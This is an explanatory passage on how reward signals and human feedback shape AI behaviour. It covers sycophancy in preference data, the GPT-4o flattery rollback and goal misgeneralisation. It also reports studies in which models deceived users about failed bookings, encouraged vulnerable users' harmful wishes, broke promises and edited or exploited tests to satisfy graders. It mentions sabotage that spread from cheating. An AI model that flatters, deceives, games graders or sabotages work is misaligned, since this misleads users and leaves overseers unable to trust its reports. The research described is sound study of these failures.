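| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement is weak overall, and much of it occurs where the user is right. For false claims about morals or relationships, the preference varies by dataset. Annotators chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one by 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3 points in Anthropic's crowd-worker data, but chose it less often by 2 points in Community Alignment. Although annotators don't prefer flattery everywhere, Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model fitted to many cases where agreement was deserved may learn to reward agreement itself, even when the user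 is wrong.

### How the preference enters the score

Shapira and colleagues worked out which comparisons create the bias toward agreement. When a prompt contains a false belief, annotators may compare two answers that agree with it, two that correct it, or one of each. Only the mixed pairs can raise agreeing answers as a group above correcting ones, because the other pairs rank answers within a single group.

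For each mixed pair, let p be the share of annotators who choose the agreeing answer. The *log-odds* of agreement are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is positive when most people choose the agreeing answer. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits people's choices, the average log-odds over all mixed pairs equals the gap between the mean scores of agreeing and correcting answers. Light training then makes agreement with the false belief more common if the average is positive and rarer if it is negative. If the formula fits only approximately, the average has to be far enough from zero to outweigh the error in the fit.

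The average log-odds can have a different sign from the majority's preference. Suppose a prompt has one correcting answer and ten equally likely agreeing ones. Nine of the ten beat the correction 60 percent of the time, and the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1 percent of the time. Agreement then wins 54 percent of the comparisons, but the average log-odds are

0.9 × ln(60/40) + 0.1 × ln(1/99) ≈ −0.09

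Very light training therefore makes agreement slightly rarer, although heavier training reverses this by favouring the other nine answers.

Collecting prompts from both sides of a debate doesn't remove this kind of bias. Annotators may favour answers that agree with the user, whether the user thinks a policy failed or succeeded. Their choices then favour neither side of the debate, but the reward model still learns to give higher scores to answers that agree with the user.

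Shapira's team conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers, since that person may share the prompt's misconception. Chatbot Arena's users judge answers to their own prompts, and their choices strongly favoured agreement with false moral claims. This fits the conjecture but doesn't test it, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and the instructions people received.

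The researchers tested how often finished reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a mistaken belief, either by having the user suggest a wrong answer or by having the user challenge a right one. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored all 128 with several public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, and the correcting answers did on the rest.

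The researchers then tested whether this difference predicted the effect of optimisation. Using answers from another model, they divided the prompts into those where agreement scored higher and those where correction did, then applied best-of-N selection to each group. As N increased, sycophantic answers became more common in the first group and less common in the second. This supports the idea that a biased score can lead to biased behaviour. But the experiment began with reward models that were already trained, so it didn't trace their bias back to particular human choices.

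### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

Shapira's team propose a correction that leaves the rest of the reward alone. Whenever the user's belief is false and the answer endorses it, the developers subtract a penalty λ from the score:

corrected score = r(answer) − λ

They set λ just high enough that training doesn't make such endorsements more common than they were in the starting model, so any flattery already in that model remains. If every agreeing answer scores exactly 1 more than every correcting one, λ is 1. The researchers proved that, of all the models that make such endorsements no more often than the starting model, the one trained on the corrected score is the closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced.

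The penalty depends on a reliable detector of agreement, and developers also need to know which beliefs are false. An answer can endorse a belief without stating it, by mentioning only the evidence for it. Suppose 10 percent of the starting model's answers agree with the user's mistake, these answers score 1 point higher than the rest, and the detector misses one in five of them. With λ = 1 and k = 5, training still raises the share of agreeing answers to 77 percent, compared with 94 percent without a penalty. The detector now misses nearly all of these agreeing answers.

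The same researchers see their analysis as an argument for feedback from written rules or AI models, which might not inherit annotators' biases. But a grader's instructions can reintroduce the bias. Bhattacharjee's team asked a language model to write grading rubrics for desirable qualities such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team trained a small model on rubrics for 20 qualities, and on opposite rubrics that played each quality down. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 percent with the rubrics that emphasised the qualities and 36.9 percent with their opposites. The effect is modest, and the team had picked qualities likely to show it. With 20 qualities chosen at random, the effect went in both directions.

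### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. By Sunday the company could see a problem with the model's behaviour. The updated model flattered users, and according to OpenAI it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Late on Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

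The update combined the new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with several other changes, including ones to ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In its early assessment, the company wrote that each "may have played a part" in weakening the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and so "likely" amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

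Before launch, OpenAI ran its usual tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran *A/B tests*, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but no pre-launch test measured it directly. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong call.

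The A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and how much people used the product, so they relied on the same kind of approval as the new training signal. If users give answers a thumbs-up because the answers flatter them, those ratings raise the reward for flattery during training and count as success in the test. A larger test would have measured users' approval more precisely without showing whether they were better off. When the people who supply feedback share a mild preference for something harmful, training can make it common, and the change will look like an improvement in a test that collects the same feedback.

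OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the rollback, attributes the problem to OpenAI focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The testers' unease was a different kind of evidence, because they were judging the model against the company's rules. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before deployment and to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

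OpenAI may have faced more internal resistance than its own account suggests. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarises a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about that spring's model, but lost the argument when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

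### What the update does and doesn't explain

OpenAI's report gives no results for a version of the update without the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from that signal. The company had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Some worrying conversations also predated the update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the Times investigation, describes emails that company leaders received in March from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

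According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in Teen’s Suicide* (2025), the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts. Fortune (2025) reports that they blame GPT-4o's inclination toward sycophancy, among other things, and that his conversations with it began in September 2024. He died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update, so the reward signal introduced in the update can't have caused his death, whatever a court decides about GPT-4o.

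### Training directly on users' approval

A controlled experiment can isolate the feedback signal, but it is less realistic. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users described a problem such as a temptation to take drugs. In another, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and users couldn't see the failure.

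The main starting model had already had safety training and behaved well in most settings. Within a few rounds of training on ratings, it was encouraging users' harmful wishes and telling them that failed bookings had succeeded. In a more realistic version of the drug-use setting, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the descriptions of these users hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up 2 percent of all users, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. It also learned to do this when the descriptions didn't say outright that anyone was gullible.

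Combining feedback doesn't protect a small group here. The model can give each kind of user the answer they reward, so the majority's ratings never conflict with the small group's. A company that tracks average approval may even see a slight improvement. If harmful encouragement raises approval among the vulnerable 2 percent from 20 to 90 percent and nothing else changes, overall approval rises by 1.4 points. When paid annotators judge the answers instead, the model usually has no information about the individual annotator, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among annotators.

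Standard tests missed much of this. Scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't change after training, and they showed no difference when 2 percent of users were vulnerable. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training helped little, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the trained model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

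The experiment used only simulated users, whose approval followed rules the researchers wrote, so it can't show how many real users would reward harmful advice. Williams and colleagues argue that their conclusion holds even if only a small minority would.

### Whether newer models flatter less

Measurements from 2026 show no steady decline in sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including models current in September 2026. Each message described a decision and which way the user was leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and they found no significant trend after 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of three generations of Google's Gemini models, found that average sycophancy scores rose from 1.43 to 1.83 and then fell to 1.48, statistically indistinguishable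 from the starting score.

These measurements don't show that ordinary users are being misled. Conlon and Schwardmann also had 1,500 people make decisions about matters such as investing and sharing money, some after talking to a chatbot and some without one. About 62 percent of the chatbot's arguments supported the user's initial leaning. Its advice still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by about 0.22 standard deviations, though most of the 249 experts surveyed had expected it to push them further apart. The researchers think people learned something from the arguments and allowed for the flattery. When they told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, 77 percent of its arguments supported the user's leaning and this benefit disappeared, but people's choices were still no further apart than without a chatbot.

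The participants also found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, which suggests that users want only so much flattery. But an average over 1,500 people making mostly everyday economic choices is weak evidence about someone in a mental health crisis, or about a group as small as the vulnerable users in Williams's experiment.

Sycophancy also varies widely between models. Bhattacharjee's team gave 14 models prompts designed to invite undeserved agreement, and they gave it between 0.18 and 47.88 percent of the time, depending on the model. On average, they did so on 34 percent of prompts from users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement and 14 percent of prompts from users who seemed open to it. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user, as a chatbot with a memory might do, increased undeserved agreement in all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points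 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were synthetic and the researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, so rates in everyday use may differ.

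## Whether a trained system pursues the score it was trained on

Training on a score makes high-scoring behaviour more common, but the trained system may not be trying to get a high score. Suppose developers train the landlord's repair system only on weeks when thirty flats have leaks and there are only enough plumbers to fix ten. The system might learn the intended goal of keeping flats dry. It might learn to do whatever its *grader* (anything that scores its actions, such as a reward model or an automatic test) scores highly. Or it might learn to send out every available plumber, because in training that always led to more repairs.

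| What the system learned to pursue | Training: thirty leaks, plumbers for ten | Three leaks, plumbers for ten | Thirty leaks, and a grader that counts only open requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry flats | Fixes ten leaks | Fixes three leaks | Fixes ten leaks |
| The grader's approval | Fixes ten leaks | Fixes three leaks | Closes all thirty requests |
| Plumber visits | Fixes ten leaks | Fixes three leaks and sends plumbers to seven dry flats | Fixes ten leaks |

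All three systems earn the same score in training, so the score can't tell developers which one they have. Outer alignment concerns whether the score matches the intended goal, and inner alignment concerns whether the system learns to pursue what the score measures. A system that seeks approval inherits every flaw in the score. A system that maximises plumber visits has a flaw of its own, which would remain even if the score were perfect. (To "pursue" something here means to behave in a way that reliably brings it about, which doesn't require desires.)

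### Wrong goals learned from correct scores

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward comes from reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin. It had learned to go right, which in training had always been the way to the coin.

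Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. In another of the team's games, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent collected more keys than it needed before opening the remaining chests.

Skill can make such mistakes worse. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside an expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot and was repeatedly penalised, although it could observe the penalties. An agent that moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. When the researchers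 instead turned the trained agent's view upside down, it merely got stuck.

Language models do this too. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples in which the model asked for the values of two unknowns before doing the arithmetic. When the researchers asked for 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct option in the training questions was always A, and the model learned to choose answers by position.

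Shah and colleagues also count InstructGPT's willingness to give harmful information as goal misgeneralisation. This example is less clear, because OpenAI had told the annotators to put helpfulness first during training. The score may have rewarded the behaviour directly, in which case the fault was in the score.

Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent's behaviour, but someone has to realise that the coin's position matters before making that change. Developers who train on human feedback have to guess which of the many features that correlated with approval the model has learned to pursue.

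### Turner's argument that reward is not the goal

In the CoinRun case, the agent learned to pursue something simpler than the score. The AI researcher Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that this is normal. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that would reliably skip the task to get the reward rather than do the task unrewarded, and expects that reinforcement learning will not generally produce one.

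The argument starts from the training algorithm, in which a reward changes the model's parameters to make certain actions more likely in certain situations. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations active at the time, which are probably about rubbish. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand the button and could press it itself, but doing so would train it to press buttons and distract it from rubbish. Nothing in its history has made it seek the button, and if it pursues tidiness, it has a reason to leave the button alone.

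Turner also answers the objection that training selects for high reward and so should produce a system that pursues it. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet people mostly want food, friends and other things that used to go along with fitness. Training that selects for reward equally selects for whatever reliably accompanies it. Theorems that guarantee convergence on the highest-scoring behaviour don't show that a real agent will pursue reward, because they assume far more exploration than it could survive.

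If this is right, looking for a score that would be safe to maximise is a mistake, because the trained agent won't maximise it. Turner draws that conclusion and recommends asking instead which ways of thinking each reward strengthens. But he limits his claim to one family of learning algorithms, allows that agents may care about reward to a lesser degree, and leaves open what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a language model.

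Christiano replied that a model which chooses actions because it expects them to be rewarded will tend to outscore one that tries to do the task, so training should favour it over time. Suppose 20 of 1,000 coding tasks have faulty tests that reject every correct program but accept some wrong ones. A model that always writes correct programs passes 980 tasks, while one that works out what each test accepts can pass all 1,000. Lukas Finnveden applied the point to human feedback, where an AI system could almost always score slightly higher by reasoning about which answer the human will rate highest. Annotators make frequent and varied errors, so such opportunities would keep appearing throughout training.

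Steven Byrnes defended Turner's claim in a weaker form, that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. An agent that already cares about the task and understands how training works might avoid trying the actions that would teach it to care about reward. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper, distinguishes the objective used in training from the one a trained model pursues, and one of its co-authors thought it already contained Turner's main point. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records a more direct objection by the writer Gwern, who holds that a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms do optimise reward.

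The rubbish-robot story is also less convincing for language models. The robot learns about rubbish long before it learns about its reward button, but a language model has usually been trained on text about rewards, graders and tests before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning may therefore be able to strengthen thoughts about pleasing a grader from the start.

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) try to reconcile these positions by asking which motives would lead a model to behave in ways that training reinforces. Several do equally well: seeking reward, seeking reward as a means to some long-term aim, and having a set of narrower habits that together earn the highest score. If the score is flawed, the intended goal does less well, because it sometimes leads to a lower-scoring action. But training selects far from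 perfectly. Many models finish it without having discovered the cheats it would have rewarded, and they stay closer to the behaviour they learned from text. How common a motive is to begin with therefore matters, as well as how highly it scores.

### The objection that modern models understand what people mean

Critics argue that old examples like the CoastRunners boat are out of date, because a system that understands people won't take a score literally. The boat had no concept of a race, but a modern language model can explain that the point of a race is to finish first, and that a landlord who asks for a shorter repair queue wants repairs done.

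A model can follow a vague instruction sensibly only if it can infer what the person probably means, and developers can describe the intended goal to it in words. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that this may make a model likely to learn the intended goal. But a model that can infer what people mean can also predict what a hurried annotator will approve of. It could pursue that approval instead of the intended goal, just as an insurance agent may know which policy suits a customer and still sell the one that pays the higher commission.

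The model's behaviour therefore depends on whether training has taught it to act on what it knows about the grader's view or the user's. If the score always rewards the intended action, training gives the model no reason to prefer the grader's view. When the two views differ, acting on the grader's view earns a higher score, and a model that understands both views better can more easily tell when they differ.

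*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) describes an example from an unfinished version of OpenAI's o3 model. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should output an even number and answered 4, so it can't have misunderstood the word "odd". The researchers picked this transcript for its clarity, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is. On tests designed to bring out such behaviour, two versions of the model took actions aimed at the grader in about 40 percent of transcripts.

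### Giving copies of a model opposite beliefs

The same researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research (which tests AI systems for deception), wanted a more reliable measure than transcripts. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Telling the model in a prompt what the grader rewards is a poor test, because a capable model may suspect a trick and give whatever answer it expects the real evaluators to like.

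The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs through further training. They generated thousands of fake documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, set in a world where some claim was true. In one set, the automatic grader that scores code rewarded one programming style and OpenAI's leadership wanted another. A second set swapped the two styles. The researchers trained one copy on each set and gave both copies the same programming tasks. The documents described what the grader rewarded and what the leadership wanted, but not how any AI system behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

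The experiments needed two parties with opposing preferences. In early trials with only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership must want to obey the law, and adopted the style. A model could similarly follow a grader's preference because it infers that users share it. Documents in which users or leaders want the opposite rule out that explanation.

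The measure is the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = rate of a style when the grader wants it and the other party doesn't − rate when the preferences are swapped

If a copy uses double quotation marks 80 percent of the time when the grader wants them and leadership doesn't, and the other copy uses them 30 percent of the time under the reverse beliefs, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. (For most comparisons the researchers used log-odds, which behave better near 0 and 100 percent.)

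They applied this to four stages of a reinforcement-learning run that was meant to increase o3's abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks and three neutral questions of style, the model sided with the grader more as training went on. Its choices among users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law changed much less, which counts against the explanation that later versions were just better at absorbing documents.

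The researchers then replaced programming style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then faced a task it could complete only with that tool.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it read any documents, so reading that the grader rewarded completion hardly changed its behaviour. Its behaviour changed when it read that the grader rewarded honesty, even though its developers, according to the same documents, wanted completion. A second test, in which the model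 was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

In one transcript, the late version recalled that leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure, worked out that the tests would fail if it kept its word, and decided to make the promise and break it. This is the study's strongest evidence against the idea that understanding is enough, because the model had the relevant knowledge about both parties and still acted on the grader's preference.

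The team also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. On one style feature, the average grader gap for the open model gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 points to 86 after this training, while the gap for another model, Kimi K2.5, rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating seems to have come with a broader sensitivity to graders.

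The o3 evidence is limited because it comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, and those versions were never released to the public. Training on fake documents may also have changed the models in other ways. The method failed one of its own checks. A model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks, perhaps because that training was too weak. A small gap elsewhere might mean only that the model didn't recall the documents.

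The study doesn't refute Turner either. A model that breaks a promise in order to finish a task both completes the task and gets the reward, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would choose reward alone. The experiment also doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. Its grader ran automatic checks on code, so showing that a chatbot trained on combined human ratings is equally sensitive to what its annotators like would take another experiment.

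Training against reward-seeking may only hide it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* proposes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own reward in an isolated setting. A model that cares only about its current reward should accept. If developers then penalise models that accept, they may get models that distrust such offers, or that give up reward now to keep their influence later.

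### When cheating spreads

In November 2025 Anthropic also reported that models which learn to cheat on training tasks with flawed tests can go on to deceive people and sabotage work in other ways. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The hints matter because a model that never finds a way to cheat has no rewarded cheating to generalise from.

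Instructions during training also mattered. Surprisingly, strict prompts against cheating made the wider misbehaviour more likely. One plausible reason is that a model rewarded for cheating against instructions learns that disobeying earns reward, whereas a model whose instructions permit the same cheat is still obeying them. Developers call permitting the cheat *inoculation prompting*, and Højmark and colleagues describe it as a partial remedy. The reward for a given cheat is the same whether the instructions forbid or permit it, which is good evidence that a score alone doesn't determine what a model learns.

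The spread may also depend on the setting. Mallen and Shlegeris describe an Anthropic model that cheated to get reward when it wrote code but behaved well in ordinary chat. Testing such a model only in chat would miss the problem.

Models that researchers haven't trained to cheat can also cheat. In June 2026, according to Højmark and colleagues, the evaluator METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

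### Which versions of the argument need this premise

A chatbot can flatter its users without having a goal. If flattering answers score higher, training makes them more common, which is enough to explain how a reward signal could have contributed to the GPT-4o incident. Best-of-N selection is an even clearer example, because it picks the highest-scoring answer without changing the model. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that a scoring error can also spread when developers keep revising a stored prompt to raise the score. In all these cases, the optimiser is the procedure around the model, so this version of the problem remains even if Turner's argument is entirely correct.

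The theorems about catastrophe make a stronger assumption, that the system keeps searching for higher scores in situations nobody anticipated. A planner built to maximise a learned score does this by design. A trained model might do it if it has become a reward-seeker, but might not if it has only a collection of habits. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that a capable reward-seeker has an incentive to find new ways to get reward, while a model that only repeats cheats from training is unlikely to pursue a strategy unlike anything it has done before. The energy-grid agent could edit its simulator out of habit if similar edits had earned rewards in training. But it would have to be pursuing the score, or something close to it, to invent that strategy for the first time after deployment.

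Arguments that an AI system would seize resources or resist shutdown assume that it has a long-term goal. Almost any such goal could make these actions useful, even if it isn't the training score. A model that cares only about the reward for its current task has less reason to seek lasting power, at least if the task is short. A model that learned a long-term goal other than the score could be more dangerous, even if every annotator had judged perfectly and the score had combined their judgments without error.

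## How a wrong objective differs from a programming error

A mistyped line of code and a mistaken idea of what people want can both make a trained system do harm, and the results may look alike. Engineers tell them apart with two questions, which the software engineer Barry Boehm phrased in 1984. For *verification*, they ask whether they are building the product right, meaning that the system matches its specification. For *validation*, they ask whether they are building the right product, meaning that the specification matches what people need.

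An *implementation error* makes a program depart from its specification. A *specification error* is a fault in the specification itself, which a correct program carries out. Verification can find implementation errors, but a system with a specification error may pass every test because the tests come from the same faulty specification.

### Two failures in one project

OpenAI's first attempt to train a language model on human preferences produced clear examples of both a wrong objective and a programming error. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes training a version of GPT-2 on several tasks, including continuing a passage from a book in a positive way and summarising Reddit posts and news articles. The team used RLHF, with annotators choosing the best of four outputs for each prompt.

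In the first task, someone reorganising the code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Instead of the reward minus the penalty, the model in effect maximised

−r − β × ln(new probability / starting probability)

The penalty still kept the text fluent, but the model now earned reward for whatever annotators liked least. They had been told to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, no matter how innocent the opening passage was.

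The reweighting formula for ideal training shows how much a reversed sign can change the result. Suppose one output in 1,000 is explicit and scores 3 points below the rest. At an optimisation pressure of k = 3, correct training makes explicit outputs about 8,000 times less likely relative to the others. Reversing the sign makes them more likely by the same factor, which raises their share from 0.1 percent to 89 percent.

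This fault was in the code, and anyone who read a few outputs could have seen that something was wrong. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed only after training had finished. They don't describe the repair, but correcting the signs and training again should have been enough. They suggest giving annotators something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any factory worker stop the production line.

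In the summarising task, the code worked. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the text, 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news articles. Annotators preferred its summaries to ones written by people for 96 percent of the posts and 84 percent of the articles. They liked an even cruder method, copying the first three sentences, slightly better than the model's summaries.

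OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) gives two explanations for why annotators preferred copied summaries to human-written ones. The instructions told annotators to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. Annotators also wanted to work quickly, and checking whether a summary copies the text is much faster than checking whether it is a good summary. The researchers disagreed with the annotators, finding the human-written summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message.

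The researchers found this fault by reading the summaries and counting copied sentences. More tests of whether annotators liked the summaries would not have revealed it. The researchers also checked how often two people picked the same best summary out of four Reddit summaries. An annotator and a researcher agreed 38 percent of the time, while two researchers agreed 61 percent of the time. Random choices would agree 25 percent of the time.

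The repair took a new project. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, blamed the earlier failure on a mismatch between what researchers wanted and what annotators judged. They stopped collecting comparisons continuously during training and used large batches, which made quality easier to control. They also gave annotators detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and told them regularly how they were doing. Annotators then agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. (These were choices between two summaries, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019.)

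The same team used larger models and started them from a version trained on human-written summaries, so better annotation can't be the only reason the model improved. But the annotators' standards seem to have changed. In 2019, annotators had preferred a Reddit post's first three sentences to the human-written summary 97 percent of the time. In the new project, simple copying did poorly with human judges. Larger models can't explain that change, since copying the opening of a post requires no model. The researchers had also filtered the posts by subject and summary length, however, which may explain part of it.

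For news articles, the new annotators still preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written summary, and the researchers generally agreed when they checked by hand. Some of what looked like an annotation fault in 2019 may have come from poor human-written summaries.

### Comparing the two failures

| | Reversed sign | Learned copying |
|---|---|---|
| Where the fault lay | In the code | In the annotators' choices and instructions |
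| Whether tests against the specification reveal it | Yes, because the outputs' correct scores fall | No, because annotators prefer the outputs |
| Effect of more data or capability | A better reward model makes the outputs worse | More choices of the same kind reinforce copying |
| Repair | Restore the signs and retrain | Retrain annotators, collect new comparisons and retrain |
| Who can recognise the fault | Almost anyone who reads the outputs | Someone who knows what the summaries are for and checks more than accuracy |

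A common warning about AI is that experience with ordinary software gives people the wrong expectations. The warning is useful, but it exaggerates how well those expectations hold for ordinary software. People expect faults to be in the code, where careful reading can find them. They also expect bugs to stay fixed, a program to do the same thing each time, and a competent team to deliver what the specification requires.

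In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Prokop classified 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, most of them in spacecraft and aircraft. The fault was in the code or its logic in 58 percent of them. The rest came from stored settings, unexpected sensor readings or operators' commands, so engineers already had to look well beyond the code for faults.

Reading the training data is also a better way to find some AI faults than the warning implies. A person would need more than 85,000 years to read FineWeb, a public dataset for training language models that contains about 11 trillion words. But the summarising model learned its objective from 60,000 comparisons, which one person could review in 1,000 hours at a minute each. Knowing what to look for is harder, because a reviewer who shared the annotators' taste would find nothing wrong.

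Fixing a bug doesn't reliably make software safer either. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) cites a study of 3,140 medical device recalls. Faulty software caused 242 of them, and in 192 of those the defect was introduced during maintenance. The reversed sign in GPT-2's training code also came from a change to existing code. Still, a programmer who has corrected a calculation can often show that the same error can't recur. Retraining, by contrast, changes a model's behaviour in many situations at once, and a model that passes on the prompts developers tried may still fail on a reworded one.

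Conventional software and AI systems differ little in how repeatable their behavior is. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed several patients in the 1980s, gave lethal doses depending on how fast the operator typed, and developers can make many AI tests repeatable by fixing the timing and the random numbers. The two differ most in whether developers can expect a system to meet its specification. A team can specify that a chatbot must never help with a crime, but no training method guarantees that it won't.

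The two GPT-2 failures can't be neatly separated by whether better data or a more capable model would have fixed them. With the sign reversed, a reward model that better predicted annotators' choices would have led to worse outputs, because it would have identified more precisely what people hated. A more capable model might have helped with the copying failure, since it could have paraphrased accurately, but annotators who used copying as a shortcut for judging accuracy would still have marked its paraphrases down.

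Penalising copying, the obvious fix for that one behaviour, might have made the summaries more fluent but less accurate. The researchers also trained a version that began by learning from human-written summaries. It copied whole sentences only 6 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 30 percent for news. They checked 30 of its summaries of each kind and found that 11 of the Reddit summaries and 20 of the news summaries were accurate, compared with 26 and 29 for the model that copied more.

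### The objection that specification errors are familiar

Engineers can reasonably dispute the claim that a wrong objective is a new kind of danger, because they have known for decades that the worst failures often come from software that does exactly what its designers asked. Leveson examined five spacecraft accidents in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* and concluded that almost all software-related aerospace accidents involve flawed requirements or a misunderstanding of what the software should do.

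One of the five was the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The lander's legs had sensors to detect touchdown, and engineers knew these gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. The software requirements didn't mention this. The most likely explanation is that the software treated the false signal as a landing and switched off the engines 40 metres up, so the lander hit the ground at 22 metres per second.

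Leveson also cites Lutz's work on 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that threatened safety came most often from gaps between the written requirements and what the system needed, or from misunderstandings about how the software interacted with the rest of the system.

The National Research Council describes a case from Afghanistan in which a US soldier entered the coordinates for an air strike into a handheld device, saw a low-battery warning, changed the battery and pressed "Fire". The designers had made the device reset the coordinates to its own position after a battery change. The strike reportedly killed three soldiers. The Council attributes the error to the safety properties that guided the design, which did not take the wider system into account.

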